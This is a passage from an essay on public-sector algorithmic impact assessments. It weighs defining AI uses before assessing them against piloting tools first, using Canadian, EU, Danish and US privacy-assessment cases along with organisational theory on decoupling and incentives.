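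Other answers look careless. To explain why the effects on rights and dignity would be small, the department pasted in the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. It said in one place that the system connects to other IT systems and in another that the information stays in a closed system with no such connections.

This assessment is not a good example to follow, but it gives some support to the people who want uses defined first. Because the department committed to one use and published its answers, an outsider can work out who might lose money and argue that "little to no impact" was the wrong answer.

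### The same form for a chatbot with no stated use

Suppose the benefits agency is a Canadian department that has bought its chatbot without deciding what to do with it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the current questions. The agency can answer many of the questions about the product. The chatbot is commercial software from an outside company, the algorithm is secret and hard to explain, and the model generates content. The agency can also truthfully answer the question about its motive, because one of the options is "Use innovative approaches".

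It gets stuck on the questions about people.

| What the agency has to state | Letters about eligibility | Chatbot with no stated use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client needs the system will address | Quicker, clearer answers to claims | None identified |
| How the agency will confine the system to those needs | Staff use it only for claim letters | No needs to confine it to |
| The administrative decision it supports | Whether a claimant qualifies | Unknown |
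| How long the effects last, and whether they are reversible | Perhaps months, until an appeal succeeds | Unknown |
| Whether it uses personal information | Yes, including income records | Unknown |
| The share of clients it will affect | Everyone who makes a claim | "Unknown" is an available answer |
| Whether testing data represent those clients | The agency can compare them with past claims | "Unsure" is an available answer |

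The secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing makes a project look safer. Suppose the department behind the insurance project had not known whether its model would concern social assistance, use personal information, combine sources or connect to other systems. If each unknown answer scored zero, the project would have scored 15 points instead of 30, or 12% instead of 24%.

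On the current form, the questions about the system and the algorithm together carry at most 32 points, or 19% of the total. If the agency scored every unknown as zero, a chatbot with the worst possible answers about its technology would be a Level I project. A real total would probably be somewhat higher, because some of the lowest answers may carry a point and the agency would know a few things about the data. If the agency instead gave every unknown the highest score, ordinary office assistants would move towards Level IV whether staff used them for agendas or asylum claims. The agency would learn little about the chatbot from either result.

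In practice the agency might never open the form. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems by what they do. The directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs clients to government websites. It covers an AI summary of client information for an officer deciding eligibility, but not a summary of an unclassified news article. One general-purpose chatbot could do all four jobs, so nobody can tell whether the directive applies until the agency chooses which ones it will do.

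A department can assess this kind of work if it commits to a task. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers an AI tool that summarizes the records in veterans' disability claims and links to the original documents so that staff can check them. Employees make the final decision on every application.

### When staff use the tool for something else

The main objection to this approach is that a team can declare whichever use is easiest to get approved, and its staff may find other uses anyway. The objection applies most strongly to general-purpose tools. The insurance model can do little besides sort claims into three groups, but if an agency approves a chatbot for drafting letters, caseworkers could be using it for advice on eligibility the next morning, without any change to the software.

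Canada's form includes a question about how the department will confine a system to the needs it has listed. Employment and Social Development Canada described the government's approval rules and its own spot checks, which would find some mistakes but wouldn't prevent a new use. The answer didn't affect the score.

The government's main remedy is to require a new assessment when the use changes. Under its scope guide, a system counts as significantly modified if a department starts using it for a different group of clients or for another service, even a related one. A pilot also comes under the directive if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so a department can't avoid the assessment by calling a live service a trial. These rules should work reasonably well when a manager plans the change, but they are much less likely to work when a busy caseworker pastes a file into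 the chatbot.

A declared use would still give an auditor something to check staff's actual use against. If the agency had approved the chatbot only for letters written after a caseworker's decision, an auditor who saw in the logs that staff had asked it whether claimants qualified could report a breach. Without a declared use, the auditor could tell from the same logs only that people were using the chatbot. The agency could also restrict the tool itself, for example by offering it only inside a letter template with no access to case files. That would make the declaration far more believable, but the agency would lose much of the flexibility it wanted from a general-purpose tool.

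### The European Union's version

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organizations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty falls on deployers, meaning the organizations that use a system, as opposed to the providers that develop it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and all deployers of a few kinds of system, including those for credit scoring. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, discuss what the assessment has to contain. The deployer must describe:

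- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The benefits agency could complete every item for its letters to claimants, including how staff check the letters and how it would correct any faulty ones they miss. It couldn't complete the first item for a chatbot with no stated use, and the other items depend on it.

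As in Canada, though, the agency may not know whether it has to do the assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover the evaluation of people's eligibility for essential public assistance, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) advises reading these exemptions narrowly. An agency might argue that typing up a caseworker's decision is a narrow procedural task, but it could hardly argue that about working out who qualifies. It has to know which of these the chatbot will do before it can tell whether the exemption applies.

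Ferrigno and colleagues suggest working through "what-if" scenarios, starting with a general area such as law enforcement and moving down to particular uses such as facial recognition. They argue that assessors have to consider many more scenarios for general-purpose AI. This method could help assessors think about a tool before anyone has chosen a use for it, but they would still have to guess how it will be used. Even a careful assessor may miss a use that a team leader discovers soon after the tool is introduced.

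Article 27 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as deciding on benefits. A deployer's actual deadline is the one in the final amended Act, which may differ from the proposal.

Australia also assesses AI by use case. Its Digital Transformation Agency has given government agencies until 15 December 2026 to start impact assessments for those its policy covers.

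### Deciding whether AI suits the problem

A department can fill in the Canadian form correctly for a system it should not have built. Several researchers have therefore tried to move the discussion earlier, to when an organization can still decide that AI is unsuitable.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, start with validity. A predictive model is valid if it predicts what its designers think it predicts. They argue that this comes before fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it measures. They describe three ways in which a model can fail:

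- *Target misalignment* occurs when the model predicts a stand-in for the thing people care about. For example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data only record who was arrested again, and police don't arrest people of different races at the same rate for similar conduct.
- *Attribute misalignment* occurs when the model relies on features with no plausible connection to the outcome, such as using photographs of faces to predict criminality.
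- *Population misalignment* occurs when the training data come from different people from those the model will assess. A lender knows whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have done so.

Coston and colleagues propose exposing such gaps by asking staff what they would want to know from an oracle that could see the future. Staff at a child welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then compare this with what their data contain, perhaps whether someone reports the family again within six months. People may report a family when no harm has occurred, or fail to report one when it has, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour whatever the real risk.

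The best argument for defining the use first is probably that validity depends on both what a model does and what someone wants it to do, so a tool can't be valid or invalid until someone chooses a purpose for it. Coston and colleagues wrote about models that predict an outcome, so their method needs some adapting for chatbots. A chatbot that drafts letters doesn't have a single outcome to check against. Their five-part protocol is also only a sketch, and they left the detailed questions for later work with practitioners.

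They also criticize checklists that focus on whether a team has completed every step before release. Such a checklist makes deployment the default, and a team may dismiss concerns to finish it. They would rather the team discuss whether an algorithm is appropriate for the setting at all.

Kawakami and colleagues developed their guidebook around that discussion. They contacted 19 state, city and county agencies in the United States, and four took part. Between November 2022 and June 2023, the researchers worked with 32 people: 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers or social work students with field experience, and 11 community advocates. Participants suggested questions an agency should discuss before going ahead with an AI tool, then commented on earlier participants' questions. Later participants also reviewed the proposed process for using the questions.

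One developer's story resembles cases in the garbage can literature. Agency leaders had asked for an AI tool, but the developer struggled to find out what problem they wanted to solve. Their request sounded more like "a bunch of different potential places an algorithm might fit in". They settled on a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer realized that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

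The finished guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the tool. For one question, the group gives evidence that the problem exists and that technology could help with it. For another, the group imagines that the tool works perfectly and considers what problems this might cause elsewhere. In the fraud example, the investigators' workload would have come up straight away.

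An agency would use the guidebook in four stages. A facilitator first picks the topics and decides who should attend. The group then discusses selected questions, such as the 19 recommended ones on goals, while the facilitator notes disagreements and missing information. Next, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up work and the main counter-arguments. Finally, the agency publishes the report and invites comments. The researchers first wanted everyone to agree before a project could proceed, but participants thought this impractical.

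This is good evidence that people in different jobs consider the questions important and often don't get to discuss them. It doesn't show that the guidebook leads to better decisions, because none of the agencies had yet used it on a real proposal, though they planned to explore it in pilots. The four agencies that agreed to take part may also have been unusually willing to question their own projects.

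Other methods are less elaborate. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) is for organizations without large technical teams, and recommends talking to the people a system would affect, ideally while the project is still an idea. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for leaders about how they assessed a system's value and which non-AI alternatives they considered. An agency with confusing letters, for example, might find that a better template solves most of the problem.

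An early discussion won't change much if nobody with power wants to hear the answer. In *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) list incentives and social pressure among the unsolved problems, and ask whether regulation would be needed to give such discussions force. Frontline workers in the guidebook study also thought some colleagues might not feel comfortable raising concerns in front of managers. They suggested that frontline staff meet separately first, then bring their concerns to the larger group in writing.

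Several participants wanted to return to the questions throughout a project. They expected their view of what a tool should achieve to change as they learned what the data allowed and what mistakes the tool made.

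## The view that tools should be tried before their uses are settled

People who want to try tools first agree that a team's goals change as it learns, but conclude that an aim written down before anyone has used the tool is a guess. An assessor who examines that aim in detail may be examining a use that never happens. They would rather give some staff limited access, see what the staff do with the tool, and assess the uses that turn out to be worth keeping.

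### Finding goals by acting

In his essay *The Technology of Foolishness*, James March, who helped develop the garbage can model, defended acting before settling on a purpose. He questioned three ideas that he thought modern societies take on faith: that people have purposes before they act, that they should act consistently with their beliefs and roles, and that they should choose by working out the probable effects of each option rather than relying on intuition or tradition. He thought people often find out what they want by doing something and seeing whether they like the result, and that those who act only on goals they already have are unlikely to discover better ones.

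March's remedy was playfulness, by which he meant relaxing the usual rules for a while, trying something without a good reason, and then deciding what to keep. He didn't want organizations to give up analysis. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) interprets his career as an argument that organizations need both procedural rationality and "sensible foolishness", because their goals are unstable and inconsistent.

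Suppose the benefits agency lets ten caseworkers try its chatbot on letters. After a month they notice that most of the claimants who phone about a letter are confused by one question on the application form. The agency might then decide that it wants a clearer form more than faster letters. Even a careful assessment of the letters wouldn't have led it to that decision.

On this view, an assessor can ask before the trial what might go wrong during it, and examine the tool's actual use afterward. March's argument gives no reason to skip either step. It also fits best when the people who experiment bear the consequences of their mistakes, but when a caseworker experiments with a live claim, those consequences fall on the claimant.

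### Early ignorance and late control

The other classic argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

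In the debate over AI tools, people who want uses defined first tend to stress the half of Collingridge's dilemma about how hard it is to take a tool away from staff who rely on it, while people who want to try tools first tend to stress the half about how little an assessor can foresee. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since some will be wrong. The agency could follow this advice by signing a short contract, keeping its old letter templates, and making sure enough caseworkers can still write a letter without the chatbot. An assessor could check all three before anyone had settled on a use.

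The dilemma also limits how long a trial can usefully last. People may have years between the first evidence that a power station causes harm and the point where changing it becomes very expensive, but a team can come to depend on an AI office assistant within months.

### When a pilot is worth its cost

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models part of this argument. A firm can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. In the next period, it sees how much AI has improved and, if it hasn't yet deployed the system, decides whether to do so. This is a real options model, which puts a value on being able to decide later.

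In each period in which the firm uses AI, it earns

A × k × m,

where A is the economic importance of the use, k is the firm's own ability to use AI well, and m is the quality of the AI available. Deployment has a large cost that the firm can't recover. A pilot costs much less and earns nothing directly, but it raises k. The other important quantity is the share of future AI improvement that a system installed today could absorb without a costly rebuild.

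In Tewari's main example, A is 1, the firm's ability is 0.8 and the quality of AI is 1. Deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. The firm expects the quality of AI to rise to 1.8, but a system installed now would capture only 20% of that improvement. The firm discounts next period's earnings by 5%.

| Choice now | What happens | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | The firm pays 2 and earns 0.8 now. Ability rises to 1.0, but the system works as if AI quality were only 1.16. | −0.098 |
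| Pilot | The firm pays 0.12. Ability rises to 1.2, so deploying later pays if AI quality exceeds 1.67. | 0.117 |
| Wait | The firm pays nothing. Ability stays at 0.8, so deploying later pays only if AI quality exceeds 2.5. | 0.014 |

The pilot beats waiting because it reduces how good the AI must be for deployment to be worthwhile. With its current ability, the firm would need AI far better than it expects. After a pilot, AI of the expected quality is good enough. The pilot would still beat waiting at a cost of up to about 0.22.

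Deployment would be worth more than the pilot if the installed system could absorb more than about 48% of the improvement. At 80%, deployment would be worth 0.358. A firm that can swap in a better model without rebuilding everything therefore has less reason to delay deployment.

Tewari's main result is that rapid progress can be a reason to experiment more and commit later. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both piloting and waiting more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints. This uncertainty doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average outcome. But a pilot is justified only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs, which rules out a polished demonstration that teaches staff nothing they could use with the next model.

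The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real firms, and Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI. The formula also includes the importance of a particular use, so the firm must already have one in mind. The model is therefore a good argument for delaying commitment, but a much weaker one for handing out a tool and waiting for uses to appear.

The model also leaves out harm to people outside the firm. It counts only the firm's own surplus, and the most the firm can lose on a pilot is the pilot's cost. In the example, running the pilot is worth 0.103 more to the firm than waiting, which is less than the pilot costs. If the pilot did more than 0.103 of harm to customers or claimants, waiting would be better overall, but the firm would still run the pilot unless a law or contract made it pay for the harm.

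### The complaint about caution

Many people who favour trying tools first care less about theory than about how long it takes to get permission. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports on interviews with current and former technologists from eight US agencies. Several who had expanded a pilot successfully said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. White House directives under both Biden and Trump had also given them cover. Even talented technologists might choose something safer and more conventional if they doubted that their leaders would support an experiment. Some senior officials were interested but had no money to divert from urgent work, and others didn't understand the technology or have time to learn about it.

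Speed matters more for AI than for most software, because a pilot that starts today may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Nearly 60% of the AI uses whose stage was reported were in a pilot or had not yet reached one. Brookings interprets this as a sign of rapid growth, but the share could be just as high if projects were getting stuck.

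Public comments to the White House science office contain more specific complaints about rules than the interviews do. Commenters objected to security approvals that examine a system at one point in time and may have to be repeated after a major change, and to purchasing rules that slow repeated small improvements. The Paperwork Reduction Act can also require an agency to get approval before it surveys the public, and approval takes six to nine months. That delay should worry cautious people too, because an agency that wanted to ask claimants whether their letters were correct might wait longer for permission than the pilot was due to last.

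The interviews are good evidence that people inside agencies feel held back and that a manager's support helps. The interviews can't show how many useful tools agencies lost through caution, or how many harmful ones they avoided. People whose pilots succeeded may credit a supportive boss, but people whose pilots failed may have had one too. Slow reviews also aren't always thorough. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

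### Denmark's 40 signature projects

From 2020 to 2022, a Danish public fund supported 40 "signature projects" that tried out AI, 20 in municipalities and 20 in regional health services. *AI in public administration* (Laage-Thomsen and Ratner, 2025) describes their purpose as gaining experience with AI in the public sector. In yearly budget deals, the government and the associations of municipalities and regions agreed on 15 projects in the first year, 13 in the second and 12 in the third, according to the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2022). The first 15 received between 1.6 and 8.7 million kroner each.

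The national programme's original purpose was therefore to learn about AI, but each applicant had to propose a concrete project. In later rounds the fund also looked for more mature proposals that other authorities could copy. Teams developed 88% of the solutions specially for their projects, mostly before office chatbots were common. The Danish programme is a fair test of learning by trying, but a weaker test of giving staff a general-purpose tool.

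Many teams changed course even though they had started with a named use. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekterne* (2024) found that only half of the project teams agreed that they had examined their use case well enough before starting. Fifteen projects changed course, six mainly because of their data, five because the use turned out to be less valuable than expected, and four for legal reasons. Aarhus ended up trying to speed up work that was already going well. Roskilde found that its original plan was irrelevant to the tool's intended users, so it changed the plan and got a solution into regular use. This fits March's idea of finding a goal by acting, though Roskilde might have learned the same thing with less effort from a few conversations with those users.

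| Status in the 2024 evaluation | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Finished and in regular use | 6 |
| Finished without reaching regular use, mainly for legal reasons | 4 |
| Finished without reaching regular use, because the tool did not perform well enough | 4 |
| Finished without reaching regular use, because of resources, data or organization | 8 |
| Still running | 18 |

Of the 22 finished projects, 27% had reached regular use. That share could change substantially, because 18 projects were still running and three of those were already in operation or monitoring.

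The six successes were in areas with less sensitive personal data, and their tools didn't support decisions about people's rights or safety. One tool calculates how many cars and bicycles a municipality needs, and Aarhus used it to remove 13 cars from its home-care fleet. Another sorts incoming mail in Norddjurs.

Some gains came from simpler software. Copenhagen set out to use machine learning to check building applications and find similar past cases. Legal doubts about data transfers halted both uses, but seven software robots that automate routine steps saved as much work as five full-time employees do.

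If the purpose was to gain experience, the programme did better than the 27% figure suggests. In the evaluation, 82% of projects reported new skills and 79% a better understanding of the technology. These figures are self-reported, and people who have spent public money on a project are unlikely to say they learned nothing. The Agency for Digital Government's *Knowledge Assessment of Projects of the Danish National Artificial Intelligence Uptake Fund* (2021) also includes ten recommendations from the managers of the first 15 projects, one of which was to "avoid technology fixation".

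### What stopped the others

Køge municipality built a tool to predict which people receiving home care would be admitted to hospital within 30 days. It identified about half of the admissions, and about 80% of its predictions were correct. Nurses used it in a trial, but the municipality couldn't find a clear enough legal basis for using it regularly, because the tool counted as profiling, which the Danish data protection authority regards as especially intrusive.

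People who want uses defined first could fairly point out that a lawyer needed only a description of the tool to raise this problem. But when Aarhus asked its own data protection officer, a law firm, the municipalities' association and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, none gave it a clear answer. The authority issued guidance and rulings during the projects, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen thinks the projects helped bring the legal problems to light sooner. Trying the tools did help Denmark find a gap in the law, but it was an expensive way to do so.

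*Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, a table of all 40 projects, describes one that changed its use and still met a legal obstacle. It began as a tool to help caseworkers decide whether to cut an unemployed person's benefit after a missed appointment. The team came to think this would replace individual judgement with a rule, and switched to predicting who would be unemployed only briefly. Under a June 2022 ruling by the data protection authority, the new use also counted as profiling, for which municipalities had no specific legal basis in employment services. Job centres also stopped dealing with people in their first months of unemployment, and the project ended early.

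Other projects stopped because of their results. In Odense, three job advisers helped to design a tool that recommended employment programmes, and represented their colleagues during its pilot. The municipality then rejected the tool because it offered too little statistical certainty and too little value. Pilots are meant to allow such decisions, and a form completed beforehand probably could not have shown whether the tool was good enough.

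### A pilot has to look for harm

The best reply to the try-first view is that people can't learn whether a tool is safe just by using it for a while. Trials also need someone to measure the harm and someone who can end them.

Suppose the benefits agency pilots its chatbot on 500 letters a month for three months. At the same rates as before, 30 of the 1,500 drafts contain an error that matters, and staff catch 21 of them but send out the other 9. The agency sees the corrections and the time it saved, but it learns about the 9 only if a claimant complains or someone checks the letters again. If it rechecks a random 150 letters, there is a 39% chance that the sample includes none of the 9.

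The measure an organization chooses also affects what it learns. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) explains that organizations repeat a routine more often after it meets a target and less often after it misses one. If the agency's target is letters per day, a pilot that meets it will strengthen the habit of using the chatbot whether or not the letters are right.

The agency could learn more safely by having the chatbot redraft letters for old claims, where the agency already knows the correct answer and nothing goes to a claimant. Aarhus did something similar with a tool to identify urgent reports of concern about a person's welfare. It ran the model in "shadow production", alongside the normal work, and judged that the model performed too poorly to be worth using, probably in part because it had less information than the caseworkers. A shadow trial allows an organization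 to reject a bad tool before staff rely on it, though it can't show how they would behave if they did.

The Danish record gives mixed support to the reply. The teams often measured whether a tool worked, and some dropped it when it didn't. But measured harm to the public was not among the reasons given for why the 16 projects ended without regular use. This doesn't prove that the trials were harmless or that nobody looked for harm. Legal limits on profiling exist partly to prevent harm, and may have stopped some tools before any occurred. In one energy project, Copenhagen noticed that the system could make the air or temperature in buildings worse for the people inside, because someone was paying attention to more than energy costs, and the city managed to fix the problem.

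Digitaliseringsstyrelsen advises future projects to decide at the start how many errors they can tolerate, and to compare the tool's errors with those people already make. Tewari reaches a similar conclusion for firms, arguing that a pilot needs one observable condition for moving to deployment and another for abandoning it, or it may become a permanent expense. Such conditions are more important because US rules let some limited pilots of high-impact AI go ahead without the minimum practices.

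The Danish projects also show that public bodies can end a trial, although the endings were sometimes incomplete. One municipality put a rehabilitation tool "to sleep" without formally stopping it. *The beginning of AI-driven welfare?* (2025) finds that several projects continue as prototypes or partial systems after their official end.

The way the tools were funded probably made it easier to stop using them. The national fund paid for development, but each municipality or region had to find its own budget to keep a tool running. Someone therefore had to decide that the tool was worth paying for, and in many cases nobody did. By contrast, when a chatbot comes with an office-software contract, the agency keeps paying for it unless somebody decides to stop.

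## The view that incentives matter more than the order of steps

Danish municipalities had a reason to question a tool because they had to pay for it themselves. People who hold this view think incentives like this determine how an assessment turns out, whether an organization chose the tool or its use first. They look at who carries out the assessment, what that person can refuse, and who checks the work.

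Suppose the head of claims at the benefits agency chooses letters as the task for a chatbot, and a deputy whose promotion depends on clearing the backlog assesses the chatbot before the agency buys it. At a second agency, staff already have the chatbot when an outside reviewer with the power to block it tests 500 letters. On this view, the second agency will probably find more of the problems, even though it took the steps in the wrong order.

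### How a form can leave the work unchanged

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them. A company needs No Smoking signs, for example, even if no one enforces them. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organizations have so many formal rules and offices when researchers kept finding that staff often ignored them. They called these procedures "myths" because people take their value for granted, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. An organization that adopts them looks responsible and finds it easier to get money and support, while one that doesn't may look negligent.

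These procedures take time and may not suit the work, so organizations often keep them separate from it. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers set vague goals, leave the details to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. Close inspection would challenge that assumption, so organizations keep inspection to a minimum, and outside bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

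At the benefits agency, decoupling might happen like this:

1. Other agencies introduce AI assessment forms, and legislators ask the benefits agency where its form is. It copies one.
2. The agency gives the form to a compliance officer who has never worked on claims. Caseworkers go on drafting letters as before.
3. The form asks whether a person reviews the chatbot's output, and the officer ticks "yes". Nobody has to record that checkers miss 30% of the faulty letters.
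4. The head of claims signs because the officer has completed the form. The officer, in turn, trusts the head of claims to run the checks properly.
5. An auditor confirms that every tool has a signed form, but doesn't reread any letters.
6. A claimant complains to a newspaper, and the agency produces the form to show that it acted responsibly.

Thirty faulty letters still go out each month. Nobody has lied, and the result would be the same whether the officer filled in the form before or after the purchase. Standard wording makes the third step even easier, and the US federal inventory also contains template justifications.

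Meyer and Rowan didn't consider decoupling fraud. They thought people who trust one another often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupling makes organizations less effective overall, but they expected less of it where outsiders can easily judge the product. This suggests that a form is more likely to be an empty exercise for a general-purpose assistant than for eligibility letters, because someone can check a letter against the claimant's file, but it is hard to say what an assistant should have achieved.

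The 1977 article presents a theory with examples and proposes ways to test its claims, but reports no tests. The theory is also easy to apply to almost any bad form after the fact, so it needs evidence about when forms do change the work.

### One law, two departments

Some of the best evidence comes from privacy impact assessments. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US agencies to carry one out before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information. In its guidance, OMB tells agencies to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final design.

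*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compared how two departments assessed the privacy risks of the same basic technology, a chip read by radio. The State Department wanted to put chips in passports. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carry under US-VISIT, a programme that records who enters and leaves the country. Both departments were subject to the same law and guidance, and neither faced much outside oversight.

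| | State: electronic passport | DHS: US-VISIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data on the chip | The holder's details and photograph | A number linked to a database |
| Length of assessment | Seven paragraphs | 8 pages, then 33 |
| Risks | None discussed, and no mention of the radio chip | Charts of threats and ways to reduce them |
| Outside views | Public comments on a rule that took two years to prepare | Meetings with privacy and immigration groups |
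| Outcome | Protections added after criticism, with a year's delay | Design reflected the assessments, and DHS later dropped the chips |

State Department staff had discussed "skimming", or reading a chip without its owner's knowledge, by January 2003. The department didn't ask for tests until February 2005, several months after it had completed the assessment. That month, it also proposed a rule without encryption because, it said, the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. But printed information can't be read from a distance while the passport is closed. After public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption, but it never reconsidered whether to use a radio chip.

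DHS abandoned its chips in February 2007. Tests had found reliability problems, and a chip couldn't show that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessments contributed greatly to the scrutiny that led to this decision, though DHS cited performance problems.

### Why the assessments differed

Bamberger and Mulligan's main explanation is that DHS had a privacy chief with real power. Congress had created the post, and its first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to both the department's secretary and Congress. She also stopped DHS and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments. At the State Department, the senior official for privacy was an assistant secretary with many other duties. Some of the civil servants who handled compliance there had a lot of privacy experience, but none had comparable authority.

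Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and others with privacy experience, and placed privacy officers inside operating units, including US-VISIT. She helped set up an advisory committee of outside experts that met quarterly, chose its own agenda and questioned officials about their projects.

The committee can't explain much of the difference, because DHS announced its first members in February 2005, after both assessments in the comparison. The account of Kelly's influence also relies partly on an interview with Kelly. With only two cases, other differences could matter, such as DHS being a new department with few settled habits. Bamberger and Mulligan call their lessons tentative.

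Other evidence suggests that the passport assessment was typical of the State Department. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that had praised DHS's work on US-VISIT, told the Senate that most of the department's privacy assessments ran to one or two pages, compared with 25 to 35 at DHS (CDT, 2008). Length is a crude measure of quality, but two pages leave little room to discuss alternatives. Earlier that year, contractors' employees had looked at the passport files of three presidential candidates. Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) connected this to agencies' lax attitude to the assessments, though nobody has shown that a better assessment would have prevented it.

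DHS as a whole lacked a complete or current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, according to figures that agencies reported for 2006. By then Kelly had left, her post had been vacant for ten months, and a new secretary had moved some of the privacy office's authority elsewhere. This fits the incentives view, since the law hadn't changed, but Bamberger and Mulligan didn't compare the quality of assessments before and after Kelly left.

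Pressure from the budget process may also have helped. Route Fifty's *Serious about privacy* (2004) lists US-VISIT and a recreation project at the Interior Department among several prominent projects that repeatedly improved their privacy reviews. The Interior Department had no privacy office like Kelly's. OMB was then planning to tell agencies more precisely when a budget request needed an assessment.

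The order of steps doesn't explain the difference between the State Department and DHS very well. Bamberger and Mulligan suspect that the State Department never did a full assessment, or did it after developing the system. But DHS published its first US-VISIT assessment on 4 January 2004, as deployment began, and a senator had already complained that this was too late. Both departments were late, yet DHS did much better work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because DHS kept assessing the programme as it grew. Its *Authentication of ePassports Privacy Impact Assessment* (2006) lists six assessments and updates between December 2003 and March 2006. DHS was also still testing its chips when it dropped them, so it probably had less to undo.

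### When courts could stop a project

Environmental law provides a longer record. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US agencies to assess major projects that would significantly affect the environment. Many agencies resisted at first. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the later improvement to outside pressure. A White House council issued increasingly detailed guidance, and courts stopped projects until agencies had assessed them properly. The consequences of ignoring the law became much more serious, although its requirements stayed the same.

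As of 2008, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court. In 2024, OMB was still asking the public how to make these assessments more effective, including for AI. In response, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, urged OMB to make agencies comply with the existing requirements.

The US Supreme Court has interpreted the National Environmental Policy Act as procedural, so an agency that properly documents the serious damage a project would cause can still go ahead with it. Outside pressure made agencies examine the harm, but the law didn't require them to choose a less harmful project.

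### When companies assess themselves

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) considers what would happen if a law required private companies to assess the AI systems they build. The companies would have to do much of the work, because they have the technical knowledge and the records. They would also have reasons to do it badly, since an honest finding could delay a product or help someone sue them.

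Such a law would aim to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design cheaply. It would also aim to create a record of what they chose and why, which regulators could use to hold them responsible and write better rules.

Selbst expects companies to reinterpret the first goal to suit their business. Research on employment law found that companies prefer talking about diversity to talking about discrimination, because diversity is easier to justify on business grounds. Similarly, a company might turn "Could this hiring tool treat people unfairly?" into "Could this hiring tool get us sued?" Answering the second question might improve the company's paperwork more than the tool. Selbst therefore thinks only companies that want to meet the first goal will meet it.

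The second goal can still be met if many companies comply poorly. If 50 companies assess their hiring tools and 20 of the reports are useless, a regulator could still learn from the other 30 which kinds of training data cause trouble. But the companies with the worst tools have the most to hide, so the useful reports may come mainly from companies with better tools.

Outside pressure could improve both results, but each kind has a drawback:

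- *Minimum standards* leave companies less room to reinterpret a vague duty. But the more the law relies on them, the more companies may treat compliance as the whole job and the regulator as an opponent.
- *Fines* for a missing assessment get the regulator a document, though not necessarily a good one. Selbst also discusses penalties that increase with each violation, and letting a company skip the full assessment if it uses methods that regulators have already accepted.
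- *Publication* exposes assessments to criticism, but may make companies write vaguely to protect their secrets. A regulator could instead see the full version and publish what it learned.
- *Outside assessors* have more distance from the product, but they may go easy on a company that pays them.

Companies sometimes do more than the law requires. A study of trucking found this more likely among firms with large fleets and well-known names, which had reputations to protect. If leading AI companies took assessments seriously, others might copy them. Selbst admits it is hard to tell how common such behaviour is.

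Someone also has to decide which harms count. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish the impacts that an assessment measures from the harms that people suffer. The benefits agency could accurately report the number of faulty letters it sends every month without finding out how many claimants lost money. A company that chooses its own measures will be tempted to pick ones that make it look good.

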